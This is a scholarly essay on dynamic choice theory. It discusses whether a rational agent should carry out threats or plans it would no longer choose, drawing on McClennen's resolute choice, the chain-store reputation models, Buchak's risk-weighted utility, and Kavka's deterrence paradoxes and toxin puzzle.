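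Prediction is the easiest premise to relax. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player should assign a subjective probability to every later choice and then reason backwards with these probabilities, much as it would with a coin toss. A defender might think, for example, that its leaders could lose their tempers after an attack. If the rival thought so too, this possibility might deter it somewhat. But the deterrence would depend on the chance that the defender acts against its own better judgement, so it does not support the claim that retaliation is rational.

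Feasibility seems sensible for the potential addict. His later self will want something different, and he has no more reason to plan on its cooperation than on an unreliable friend's. It is less obvious that the defender should treat its later choice this way, because it wants the same things throughout and will make that choice itself. If someone asks the defender why it can't simply retaliate, "because I won't" is a strange answer, since the defender is the one who will decide.

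A better answer for the defender is that it won't retaliate because retaliating would be irrational. That answer relies on separability, because if retaliating were rational as part of the best plan, a rational defender would predict that it would retaliate, and the plan would be feasible. Unlike the addict's prediction, which rests on evidence about his future cravings, the defender's depends on a theory of rationality. The case for accepting −50 therefore rests almost entirely on separability, which the philosopher Edward McClennen rejects in his defence of resolute choice.

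### Reputation in the chain-store game

Repeated dealings can make carrying out a threat worthwhile even for an agent that accepts all three premises. Suppose the defender will face a second rival after the first. If retaliating now keeps the second rival's chance of attacking at 0.1, while not retaliating would raise it to 0.5, then retaliating loses 10 but avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. Retaliating is now the better act after the first attack as well as part of the better policy, so the original conflict disappears.

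But this calculation assumes that the second rival will learn something from the first attack. Selten's chain-store game casts doubt on that. A monopolist with branches in several towns faces one potential entrant in each, and the entrants decide in turn, after seeing what happened to those before them. In the last town, there are no later entrants to scare off, so the monopolist will share the market and the last entrant will enter. Fighting in the town before cannot change this, so the monopolist will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every firm enters and the monopolist never fights, even though fighting the early entrants to scare off the rest seems sensible.

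Few people find this convincing as a prediction, and Selten didn't either. Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) traces the result to the assumption that the monopolist's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Under that assumption, even an entrant that had watched the monopolist fight every earlier entrant would remain certain that the monopolist would share the market with it.

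Kreps and Wilson changed the game by letting entrants suspect that the monopolist might be strong, meaning that it gains by fighting even in a single town. A weak monopolist, which has the payoffs in the table above, can now fight to be mistaken for a strong one. If it ever shares a market, it reveals that it is weak, and every later firm enters.

With those payoffs, an entrant enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. The last entrant knows that only a strong monopolist would fight it, so it stays out if it thinks the monopolist is more likely than not to be strong. Suppose the entrant before it thinks the probability that the monopolist is strong is below one half. A weak monopolist can't always fight this entrant, because a fight would then be no evidence of strength and the last entrant would enter anyway. It can't always share the market either, because a fight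 would then prove that the monopolist was strong, and a weak one would gain by fighting. In equilibrium, it fights just often enough for a fight to raise the probability of strength to exactly one half, which makes the last entrant indifferent between entering and staying out.

By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight must then be p divided by one half, or 2p. The second-to-last entrant therefore stays out if 2p is more than one half, so p only has to be above one quarter. Repeating the calculation halves the threshold for each additional entrant. With ten entrants left, the threshold is 1/1,024, so a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to keep a firm out. With more than ten left, even a weak monopolist would be certain to fight. Fighting would lose it 1 immediately, but sharing would forfeit the much larger profits it could expect from later firms staying out.

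The threat is credible at this stage even though the monopolist is almost certainly weak, and the monopolist rarely has to fight because firms stay out. Milgrom and Roberts found similar results in a model where entrants suspect that the established firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. As these suspicions approach zero, so does the chance that the firm has to fight, but its ability to deter entry does not. They also point out that a threat can be credible without these suspicions if the series of entrants is endless, although many other equilibria then exist too.

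Reputation does not always have this effect. An impatient monopolist may care too little about later towns to fight. In Kreps and Wilson's model with the payoffs above, a weak monopolist shares at the first entry if it values each period's profits at less than a third of the previous period's. When both sides have a reputation to protect, they may fight a long price war in which each waits for the other to give in, even if both are almost certainly weak. Carrying out the threats is then rational, even though it costs both sides money.

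Outside information can also undermine a reputation. In Dilmé and Kolb (2025), *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, entrants receive new evidence in each period about whether the monopolist is tough, regardless of what it has done. A longer series of towns makes a reputation more valuable, but also gives the evidence more time to expose a normal monopolist. Dilmé and Kolb prove that if the cost of fighting is at or below a certain threshold and the series is long enough, even a very small initial suspicion that the monopolist is tough can deter early entrants. If the cost is above that threshold and the initial suspicion is low enough, firms enter at the start, however many towns remain.

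Reputation can therefore explain why many sensible agents carry out their threats without giving up separability. But it gives a weak monopolist no reason to fight in the last town, so the monopolist shares the market there. The defender in the retaliation example is in the same position, because its payoffs already include anything it could gain from future rivals.

### Dominated plans and unwanted information

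Sophisticated choice can have strange results for agents whose preferences are not linear in probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that permits such preferences in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Her risk-weighted expected utility begins with the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

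u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂)

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂ and P₃ the probability of getting u₃. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to improvements that are not certain, and so avoids risks that an expected utility maximiser would take.

Raiffa's urn from the previous section shows what can go wrong. If the ball is white, the agent chooses between A, a certain $1 million, and B, a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p².

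| When the agent compares A and B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, if an orange ball pays $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Before the draw, if an orange ball pays nothing | 0.0121 | 0.02 |
| After drawing a white ball, counting only what it can still get | 1 | 1.65 |

These are the usual preferences in Allais's choices. If an orange ball pays $1 million, the agent wants to plan on A before the draw, but it foresees that it will take B after a white ball. A sophisticated agent therefore expects a gamble worth 0.9901. Lotito observes that such an agent takes B in both versions of the problem, so it behaves there like an expected utility maximiser, even though its preferences between one-off gambles differ from those of a maximiser.

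Now suppose that someone offers, for a fee of 0.005 in utility, to fix the choice of A before the draw. The sophisticated agent accepts, since 0.995 is better than 0.9901. But it could have refused the offer and chosen A after a white ball, which would have given it 1 whichever ball it drew. Its plan is dominated, because another plan gives a better result in every state.

The agent has also paid to avoid free information. It would rather choose between A and B without knowing the colour of the ball than wait and find out. An expected utility maximiser would never pay to avoid this information, because its choice after the draw would also be the best one by its earlier standards.

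R. A. Briggs argues against Buchak's theory in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015). The sure-thing principle holds that if two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. The usual preferences in Allais's choices violate it. Briggs argues that agents who violate the principle can end up adopting a dominated strategy when they make several choices in sequence, and treats this as a reason to keep it.

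Buchak replies that the sophisticated agent could not have brought about anything better. It knows it would not take A after a white ball, so it cannot expect to carry out the plan that dominates its own. A critic who calls the agent irrational must also assume that its preferences before and after the draw ought to agree, which is part of what the two sides dispute. Buchak has also argued that someone cautious about risk can reasonably turn down free evidence, since evidence may mislead. She accepts that her critics have found some drawbacks in the theory, but denies that these make the people who follow it irrational.

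Agents with ordinary attitudes to risk can also buy their way into a dominated plan. Suppose the defender buys the retaliating machine for 5. It ends with −5 if the rival stays away and −115 if it attacks. If it had threatened sincerely and been willing to retaliate without the machine, it would have got 0 or −110, with the same chance of attack. The defender maximises expected utility throughout, yet its plan is worse by 5 whatever the rival does. Some proponents of the standard theory blame such losses on the lack of a free binding device, but a sophisticated agent facing the urn could offer the same excuse. A critic might answer that this agent needs the device only because of its own attitude to risk, whereas the defender needs one because its rival responds to its intentions. But that is a difference in the source of the loss, and dominance alone can't distinguish the two cases.

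## Resolute choice, which treats the adopted plan as binding

A sophisticated defender will pay for a machine to retaliate on its behalf, even though it could retaliate itself. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought a rational agent could avoid this expense. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he described a resolute chooser, who adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer another act. He developed the idea in a debate about expected utility, whose standard examples involve no adversary.

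### McClennen's conditions

Hammond argued that anyone who values acts only for their consequences must accept two axioms of expected utility theory. The ordering axiom requires a consistent ranking of options. The independence axiom requires an agent who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. McClennen broke Hammond's argument into separate conditions on choice in decision trees. Lotito formalizes the four main conditions using a policy's prospect, which is the set of outcomes it could lead to and their probabilities.

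- **Simple reduction:** if a single choice at the start settles everything the agent will do, a policy is acceptable exactly when its prospect is acceptable.
- **Agreement of normal and extensive form:** in a tree's normal form, the agent picks a whole policy at the start and has no further choices to make. In its extensive form, the agent makes each choice when it comes. A policy is acceptable in the extensive form exactly when its counterpart is acceptable in the normal form.
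- **Dynamic consistency:** at any decision point that the agent can reach under an initially acceptable policy, the continuations it finds acceptable on arrival are exactly the continuations of initially acceptable policies.
- **Separability:** the continuations the agent finds acceptable on arrival are exactly those it would accept if the rest of the tree were a new problem with no history.

McClennen illustrated the conflict between these conditions with lotteries from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent first chooses between a ticket that pays $2,401 with probability 0.34 and $1 otherwise, and a draw that gives it a 0.34 chance of reaching a second choice and otherwise pays nothing. At the second choice, it can take $2,400 for certain or gamble on a 33/34 chance of $2,500.

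If the agent compares the certain $2,400 directly with the gamble, it prefers the certain sum. But before the draw, the plan to enter and then gamble gives a 33% chance of $2,500, which the agent prefers both to a 34% chance of $2,400 and to the ticket. These preferences violate expected utility theory in much the same way as Allais's choices.

Given simple reduction, the agreement of the two forms makes "enter and gamble" the only acceptable policy at the start, while separability makes the certain $2,400 the only acceptable continuation at the second choice. Dynamic consistency requires the two judgments to match, so an agent with these preferences must violate at least one of these conditions. In his book chapter *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), McClennen concludes more generally that for any agent who violates ordering or independence, some decision tree creates this conflict.

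| Chooser | Condition it gives up | What it does | What it faces at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Enters the draw intending to gamble, then takes the certain sum | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Agreement of normal and extensive form | Takes the ticket | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Separability | Enters the draw and gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

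The sophisticated chooser accepts the policy of entering the draw and gambling later only if it can press a button at the start that will make it gamble. The resolute chooser accepts the policy with or without the button, but at the second choice it takes a gamble that it would have refused if a stranger had offered it the same two options with no earlier plan.

The same classification applies to the retaliation example if each policy has its own probability of attack. A sophisticated defender accepts the policy of threatening and retaliating only when a machine will carry it out. A resolute defender accepts the policy with or without the machine. If attacked, the resolute defender retaliates, although a defender that had made no threat and faced a choice between −100 and −110 would not.

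### Doing better without a binding device

McClennen judged the three approaches by their results. Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* explains his view that a principle is a requirement of rationality only if agents who violate it pursue their objectives less effectively than they could have. If the same draw decides the ticket's payout, the naive chooser always ends up with $1 less than the ticket would have paid. The sophisticated chooser takes the ticket, though it prefers the policy of entering and gambling.

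In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of his book, McClennen also imagines an entrepreneur who offers to enforce the better policy for a modest fee. The sophisticated chooser pays, even though it would do better, however events turned out, by carrying out the policy itself. The resolute chooser avoids these losses. It violates separability but does no worse as a result, so McClennen concluded that rationality does not require separability. Without that condition, Hammond's argument no longer establishes the independence axiom.

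In the retaliation example, the resolute defender expects −11. A sophisticated defender expects −50, or −16 if it can buy the machine for 5. McClennen's argument is most persuasive against the defender that buys the machine, because that defender ends up 5 worse off than the resolute one whatever the rival does.

The resolute defender does better on average than a sophisticated defender that has no machine, because its rival attacks less often. But if an attack comes, the resolute defender ends with −110 and the sophisticated one with −100. Someone who thinks that only the remaining outcomes matter won't accept the better average as a reason to retaliate.

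The resolute defender does not always do better than the naive one either. The naive defender's expected payoff is −10 as long as the rival cannot foresee that the defender will change its mind.

The meaning of "doing better" is also open to question. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, examines the common argument that agents who violate expected utility theory can suffer sure losses. She argues that it mixes up two standards of success, the agent's preferences between whole prospects and the more basic desires behind them. In her view, instrumental rationality (taking good means to one's ends) requires the sure-thing principle only of agents who want stable dispositions to choose. This helps McClennen against critics who treat expected utility as compulsory. But his own argument also needs a standard of success, and one is hard to find when the agent's preferences change.

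### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

McClennen pictured an agent who chooses over time as a series of selves, each with its own preferences. A sophisticated chooser treats its later selves like other people, whose behaviour it can predict but not direct. Resolute choice presupposes something like a bargain between the selves.

McClennen expected an agent to be resolute when not being resolute would leave both its earlier and later selves worse off. He called the underlying standard intrapersonal optimality. He didn't think the earlier self could bind the later one to just any plan. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he suggests that similar reasoning could help different people coordinate through rules.

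Lotito applies the idea to a game in which two players take turns. The first player can end the game with outcome d or continue. The second can then end it with c or continue, and finally the first chooses between b and a. Suppose the first player ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c from best to worst, and the second ranks them a, d, c, b. If both reason backwards from the last move, they expect the first player to choose b there. The second would therefore stop at c, so the first stops immediately at d. Both prefer a to d, and they can reach it if both continue and the first player then chooses a instead of b.

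Sometimes this standard doesn't settle which outcome to aim for. Suppose the second player instead ranks the outcomes a, c, b, d. Backward induction still leads to d, but now both players prefer either a or b to d. The first player would like to agree on b and the second on a. Lotito suggests that a theory of resolute choice may need an account of bargaining for such cases. Two naive players would end up at b in this version, so both would do better than two sophisticated players.

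McClennen's condition gives more support to keeping promises than to carrying out failed threats. In the loan example, the borrower's later self would gain 20 by keeping the money. But if it repays, it still ends with 30, whereas a borrower that could not promise sincerely expects only 10. The later self therefore benefits from being part of a resolute agent.

After an attack, the defender's later self can make no such calculation. It ends with −110 if it retaliates, while a defender that had never threatened would expect −50 and get −100 at worst. The later self can see resoluteness as a benefit only if it compares the prospects as they stood before the attack, which were −11 with the threat and −50 without it. But to make that comparison, it must already have adopted the earlier self's standpoint, which is what the bargain was supposed to persuade it to do.

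### Acting against a preference, or having a different one

The resolute chooser described so far carries out its plan while preferring to do something else. But an agent might also stick to a plan because its later preferences take the past into account. Machina defended such preferences. Lotito explains that Machina thought of a past risk as something the agent has consumed, not as something that no longer matters.

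Machina's agent evaluates its remaining options together with the possibilities that did not come about. In the version of Raiffa's urn where an orange ball pays $1 million, the risk-weighted utilities used earlier lead an agent that counts only what it can still get to plan on A before the draw but prefer B after a white ball. Machina's agent keeps the 89% chance of an orange ball in the calculation after the draw. It still values A at 1 and B at 0.9901, so it prefers A and takes it as planned.

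Lotito treats Machina's model as substantially equivalent to McClennen's because both agents carry out the original plan and violate separability. But the difference matters to anyone who defends carrying out the plan, because an agent that follows Machina's rule needs no willpower, and nobody can object that it is acting against its own preferences. A critic would have to argue that its preferences are unreasonable, for instance because a prize it can no longer win should not affect how it ranks the prizes it can still win.

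Machina's proposal does not give the defender a reason to retaliate. Suppose the defender has threatened, the rival has attacked, and the defender still includes the nine-in-ten chance of peace in its calculation. Retaliating is then worth 0.1 × (−110) + 0.9 × 0 = −11, and holding fire is worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10. Holding fire is still better, because expected utility is a sum and the possibility of peace adds the same amount to both options. The defender would favour retaliation only if it valued holding fire at −50, which assumes a 50% chance of attack, but a defender that made a sincere threat never faced that chance.

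The payoffs in the example already cover everything the defender cares about, so it places no further value on keeping a plan for its own sake. If it did, and that value exceeded 10, retaliating would be the better act and the conflict would disappear. Without that value, a resolute defender has to retaliate while preferring not to.

### Turning resolute choice into an algorithm

A resolute agent also has to work out which plan to follow. The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray wanted methods that a computer could use to advise people whose preferences depart from expected utility. His *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) begins with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black because they know the chance of red. They treat black and yellow as if each had a probability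 below one third, say 0.2.

Jaffray adds a coin toss. The agent can take a fixed bet that pays 1 for certain, plus 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The coin makes the chance of winning the 100 exactly one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow, so the agent values this bet at about 34.3. Or it can wait for the coin toss and then choose. After heads, it can have 100 if the ball is red, or 2 for certain plus 100 if the ball is black. After tails, it has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

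The best policy is to wait, then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. It pays exactly 1 more than the fixed bet in every case. But once the coin has landed heads, the bet on black no longer has a known one-third chance of winning. The agent values it at 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22 and the bet on red at 33.3, so it would choose red. It would also choose red after tails. A sophisticated agent foresees this, values waiting at only 33.3, and takes the fixed bet, which is dominated by the best policy.

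A resolute agent could avoid this by comparing all the policies at the start and adopting the best. However, a tree with ten decision points and two options at each can have 1,024 policies, and the number doubles with every further decision point. Expected utility maximisers can avoid this work by using dynamic programming, a form of backward induction that relies on Bellman's principle that the best policy for the whole tree contains the best policy for each part. The principle holds for agents who satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability, and a resolute agent has given up separability.

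Jaffray shows the problem by changing the options after tails. Suppose the agent can now bet on black instead of yellow after tails, and the fixed bet pays nothing. Betting on black after both heads and tails would give the agent an unknown chance of winning, so its best policy is to bet on red in both cases. A resolute agent should therefore now choose red instead of black after heads, even though its options after heads haven't changed. It couldn't work out which to choose by considering only what can happen after heads.

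His alternative keeps some of the advantages of working backwards. Each self first agrees to choose only acts that belong to at least one undominated policy. Jaffray calls this justifiable choice. In practice, one assigns several sets of positive probabilities to the possible events, uses dynamic programming to find, for each set, a policy that maximises expected gain, and keeps only the acts that occur in these policies. The selves then apply sophisticated choice to the remaining acts. This rules out paying to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But the selves can still combine acts from different undominated policies into a dominated policy.

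To prevent this, Jaffray has each self choose only among continuations that belong together in a single undominated policy. The procedure works backwards, with each self picking the continuation it likes best, so the final policy is undominated and still reflects the selves' preferences to some extent. He thought it unrealistic to expect unlimited cooperation, so he also considered selves who will give up only a fixed amount relative to the best continuation they know they can enforce. With that limit, the procedure may fail to find a policy that all the selves accept.

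Jaffray's trees contain no rival that reacts to the agent's intentions, but his limit on cooperation is easy to apply to the defender. The defender could plan to retaliate only if its later self would tolerate a loss of at least 10.

### Resisting temptation

Temptation looks like a favourable case for McClennen, because every self stands to gain from resolute choice. Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a woman on her coffee break. At first she most wants to watch one episode of a television show and then return to work, and she prefers watching none to watching two. After the first episode she wants to watch a second, although she still prefers one to none. Later she returns to her original preferences. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would watch a second episode, so she watches none. A resolute chooser watches one and stops. At all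 three times, she prefers this to watching none.

Thoma nevertheless denies that this makes stopping rational if success is judged by the agent's preferences at the time of choice. Gauthier argued that an agent should assess ways of deliberating and then act as the best one recommends. But once the first episode is over, the way of deliberating that best serves the woman's preferences lets her watch another.

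Gauthier also noted that people who are tempted often still want to resist similar future temptations. The woman may well want to stop at one episode tomorrow, but a rule that makes an exception just for today still suits her better than one that makes none. She could adopt a stricter rule against making exceptions, but she would now favour an exception to that rule too.

Thoma thinks that McClennen's appeal to cooperation fails however one understands the selves. If they are separate agents, the later one had no say in the resolution. She is like a farmer who comes back from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field in the hope of getting help in return. It might be kind of him to help, but he never agreed to. If the selves are stages of a single agent, the woman has changed her mind. When a farmer promises to help a neighbour who later decides to harvest alone, there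 is no point in forcing the help on him.

One could reply that the woman's preference for a second episode does not reflect what she really wants. If she has wanted to finish her work all along and briefly lost sight of that, she should stop watching because that serves her desire to finish, and she needs no theory of resoluteness to justify it. But the later preference is sometimes the better guide. Thoma cites the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman in labour who asks for an epidural after resolving to do without one. Michael Bratman's test of whether the agent would later regret abandoning the plan might separate some of these cases.

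Thoma leaves resoluteness one special role, for cases where an agent's deeper desires fit several rankings equally well. A case of John Broome's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, seems to be of this kind. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are not equally good, but neither is better than the other. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and may reasonably turn back at the foot of the mountain. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. He would avoid this outcome by sticking to either ranking throughout.

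The defender's preferences never change, so Thoma's main objection to Gauthier does not apply to this case. She points out that when two farmers with constant preferences take turns helping each other, those preferences give a fixed standard for comparing ways of deliberating. She leaves open whether Gauthier's argument succeeds there, but her analysis shows that comparing retaliation with willpower is not enough to defend it. People who admire the woman for turning off the television may do so because they think she really wants to work, whereas the defender has no hidden wish to retaliate.

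### Whether the later self can comply, and why it should

McClennen sets out the main objection to his view in *The feasibility of resolute choice*. His critics say that agents can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. When the time comes, they will choose as they would if the problem began at that point, so anyone who tries to be resolute will behave like a naive chooser. If so, the fact that a resolute agent would have done better is no criticism of sophisticated choice.

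As a claim about human psychology, this can be tested by experiment, but observing what people choose is not enough to classify them. In McClennen's example, naive and resolute choosers both enter the draw and can be told apart only by what they do at the second choice. Sophisticated choosers value the decision tree differently at the start because they don't expect to gamble.

In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2009), John Hey and Gianna Lotito recorded both their subjects' decisions and the values they placed on decision trees. They found that most subjects were either naive or resolute, with slightly more naive ones, and that very few were sophisticated. In *Dynamic Decision Making* (2011), Hey and Luca Panaccione had subjects divide a sum of money twice, with a chance event in between. They classified the majority as resolute, a significant minority as sophisticated and rather few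 as naive.

The difference suggests that the task or the method of classification affects the results. Still, both experiments are evidence that some people carry out plans they would not choose if they were deciding anew. Jaffray adds that a person's successive selves may cooperate more easily than strangers, since they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other.

A critic can accept all this and still ask what reason the later self has to comply. McClennen answers that the later self gains from the agent's resoluteness, which is plausible for the borrower but not for the defender after an attack. Gauthier answers that an agent should take its reasons from the way of deliberating that serves it best overall. A borrower that considered only its preferences at the time of repayment could not sincerely promise to repay, and would probably not get the loan. The critic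 will reply that this is a reason to be the kind of agent who repays, but not a reason to repay once the borrower has the money.

Gauthier later came to doubt whether his argument covered resolutions that a person makes alone. Thoma reports that in 1997 he held that we cooperate with other people partly because we regard them as ends in themselves, and that we do not regard our own earlier selves this way. This may give the borrower, who owes something to the bank, a reason to follow through, but it gives the defender little reason to, since the rival doesn't want the threat carried out.

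The philosopher Natalie Gold takes another approach to self-control, arguing that if an agent is a series of momentary selves, the early ones can try to influence the later ones but there is no rational way to exert willpower. She uses team reasoning to explain willpower. This is a theory of group cooperation in which teams as well as individuals can be agents. A momentary self could then ask what the whole person should do. This may be enough for someone facing temptation, because the person's lasting interests differ from a passing preference. But after an attack, the defender as a whole also prefers −100 to −110. Team reasoning would lead it to retaliate only if the team chose between policies as they stood before the attack.

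## From rational intention to rational action

A resolute defender has to mean its threat before it can carry the threat out. But meaning a threat may seem impossible when the defender knows there will be no reason to carry it out. Kavka explored this problem in two thought experiments, one about nuclear deterrence and one about a mild poison.

### Kavka's two cases

Kavka's paper on deterrence concerns what he calls Special Deterrent Situations. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

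- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offence takes place.
- This intention would very probably deter the offence.
- The offence and the threatened response would both do very great harm, and the response would do about as much as the offence or less.
- If the offence did take place, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to respond.

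His example is a nation that cannot rely on a nuclear bluff. Intending to retaliate protects it, but retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians.

The response here is far more harmful than in the retaliation example, but the threat can still be worth making. Suppose retaliation added 100 to the harm of an attack instead of 10. Threatening sincerely, and retaliating if attacked, would bring an expected harm of 0.1 × 200 = 20, compared with 50 without a threat. Kavka assumes that when so much is at stake, the right act is the one with the highest expected utility, at least if it carries only a small risk of doing something inherently evil. On that assumption, it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This is one of his three paradoxes of deterrence. The others are that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention, and that such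 an agent may therefore be right to try to corrupt itself.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) removed the adversary and the victims. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but has no lasting effects. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention at midnight, the billionaire pays in the morning. He pays only for the intention, so the recipient is free to change her mind once she has the money.

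She would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. She also cannot plan to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

The contract rules out the obvious ways around the problem. She may not give herself an outside incentive to drink, such as by promising someone who would hold her to it, or by arranging that if she doesn't drink, her assets go to her least favourite political party or a hitman kills her. She also may not have a hypnotist implant the intention, or make herself forget the relevant facts. Kavka adds that she takes no special pride in keeping promises to herself and has no evidence from earlier cases that only people who drink get paid. Like the stipulation that the defender's payoffs already include its reputation,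 these conditions ensure that the act itself brings no benefit.

If the money is worth 100 and the illness is worth −10, she gets 90 by intending to drink and drinking, 100 by intending to drink and then not drinking, and 0 by doing neither. The defender has to retaliate only if its threat fails, but the time to drink always arrives, so someone who wins the money and keeps to her intention always gets ill.

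### Four claims that conflict

Four claims about the toxin all seem plausible:

1. Formation: it is rational to form the intention to drink.
2. Execution: it will be irrational to drink when the time comes.
3. Foresight: an agent cannot intend to do something that it expects not to do.
4. Linking: if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it, provided nothing unforeseen has happened.

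The last of these is the linking principle. It fits ordinary planning, since people do not usually make plans they expect would be a mistake to carry out. The proviso would let the recipient change her mind if she learned that the toxin was deadly. The proviso doesn't help the defender, because an attack is the very condition specified in the threat. MacIntosh (2022) lists a closely related premise in Gauthier's work, that it is rational to intend an action only if one can expect performing it to be rational.

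Formation and Linking together imply that drinking is rational, which contradicts Execution. The difficulty remains even if we reject Linking. If drinking will be irrational and the recipient expects to be rational tomorrow, she expects not to drink. Foresight then implies that she cannot intend to drink, so forming that intention can hardly be rational for her.

Gauthier once rejected Execution, arguing that acting on a rational intention is itself rational. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy considers two arguments for this view and thinks both fail. One treats the intention as a promise to oneself, and the other is Gauthier's argument from self-interest. Most other answers accept that drinking the toxin would be irrational and reject Formation or Linking.

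### Whether a rational agent can form the intention

Kavka himself argues that without tricks, the recipient cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He holds that an intention has to rest on reasons for acting, and she has no reason to drink. If intending were like giving oneself a command, she could just give the command at midnight. He compares intentions with beliefs. A reward for believing that it is raining would not make this easier to believe under a clear sky. Similarly, the million dollars gives the recipient a reason to want the intention but no reason to drink. Formation is therefore false if it means that a rational agent could form the intention by deliberating.

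Some philosophers explain this by saying that a reason for intending to do something must also be a reason for doing it. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks this is too strict. A person torn between two options may settle on one now so that she can stop deliberating and get on with urgent work. That benefit comes from having decided and is no reason to prefer either option. A weaker principle would let such benefits count as reasons for intending, but would still require her to expect some good reason for the intended act.

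Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, also offered a counterexample to the weaker principle. Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any vial of toxin he encounters, so he can control only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions also persist until he has sufficient reason to revoke them. Ted can form the intention tonight and win the money. Tomorrow he will have no good reason to drink, but he will also have no reason to revoke the intention, because he will drink in any case. The curse keeps his intention stable without giving him a reason to drink, so it isn't one of the forbidden incentives.

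Mele concludes that ordinary people fail to form the intention to drink because they are convinced that they won't even try. Rudy-Hiller traces this conviction to their more basic belief that they will have no motive that could explain their drinking intentionally. A motive can explain an act without justifying it. On this view, a defender's leaders who now think retaliation would be a mistake could still intend to retaliate if they know that an attack would enrage them, but not if they expect to stay calm.

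These accounts explain why someone who thinks drinking is irrational would have trouble intending to drink, but they do not establish that drinking is irrational. McClennen's resolute chooser thinks it is rational to carry out the best plan, so it can expect to drink and can therefore intend to. Rudy-Hiller names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent philosophers who deny that an ordinary rational agent must fail to form the intention. Kavka's puzzle is a problem for them only if they are wrong that drinking will be rational in the afternoon.

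### Becoming irrational on purpose

An agent that expects not to be rational later can sometimes escape the difficulty. Philosophy, et cetera's *Rational Irrationality* (2005) retells a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and would therefore like them killed. When tortured, he says that it is agony and asks the robber to continue. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe.

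It was rational for the man to take the drug, although what he says and does under its influence is irrational. More generally, Parfit (2001) argues that it can be in our interests to have a disposition, and rational to cause ourselves to have it, but irrational to act on it. He therefore denies that rationally choosing a disposition makes it rational to act on it, and so rejects the reasoning behind Linking.

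The defender could take a drug that made it vengeful. If the rival could detect the change, the drug would be worth up to 39 to a defender that could not otherwise make a sincere threat, as is the retaliating machine. But if the drug wore off before the attack, Parfit's argument would give the defender no reason to retaliate. The recipient of the billionaire's offer could not use this method, since taking a drug to produce the intention would presumably break the same rule as hiring a hypnotist.

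Kavka's paradox about self-corruption applies similar reasoning to morality. A defender that is unwilling to retaliate can try to become vengeful instead of handing the decision to a machine. A good agent cannot do this simply by resolving to retaliate, and might have to begin a programme of re-education in the hope of acquiring worse values. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up better habits from the other students.

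Kavka answers the objection that bluffing would be easier by arguing that a defender can bluff while it tries to change itself, and keep bluffing if the attempt fails. He also considers Thomas Nagel's remark that the idea of a justified sacrifice of one's moral integrity is incoherent, because doing what is justified preserves one's integrity. Kavka replies that a person can justifiably start a process that later makes him worse, and so lose virtue without doing wrong at the time. By the same reasoning, a nation that is already vengeful might do wrong by reforming itself if that would remove its only effective deterrent.

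### Judging the intention and the act separately

Lewis also rejects Linking, but he does not think the agent has to become completely irrational. Gauthier charges that it is inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Lewis (1984) replies in *Devil's bargains and the real world* that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so the first can be right and the second wrong. Unfortunately, if deterrence fails, forming the intention may cause the agent to retaliate.

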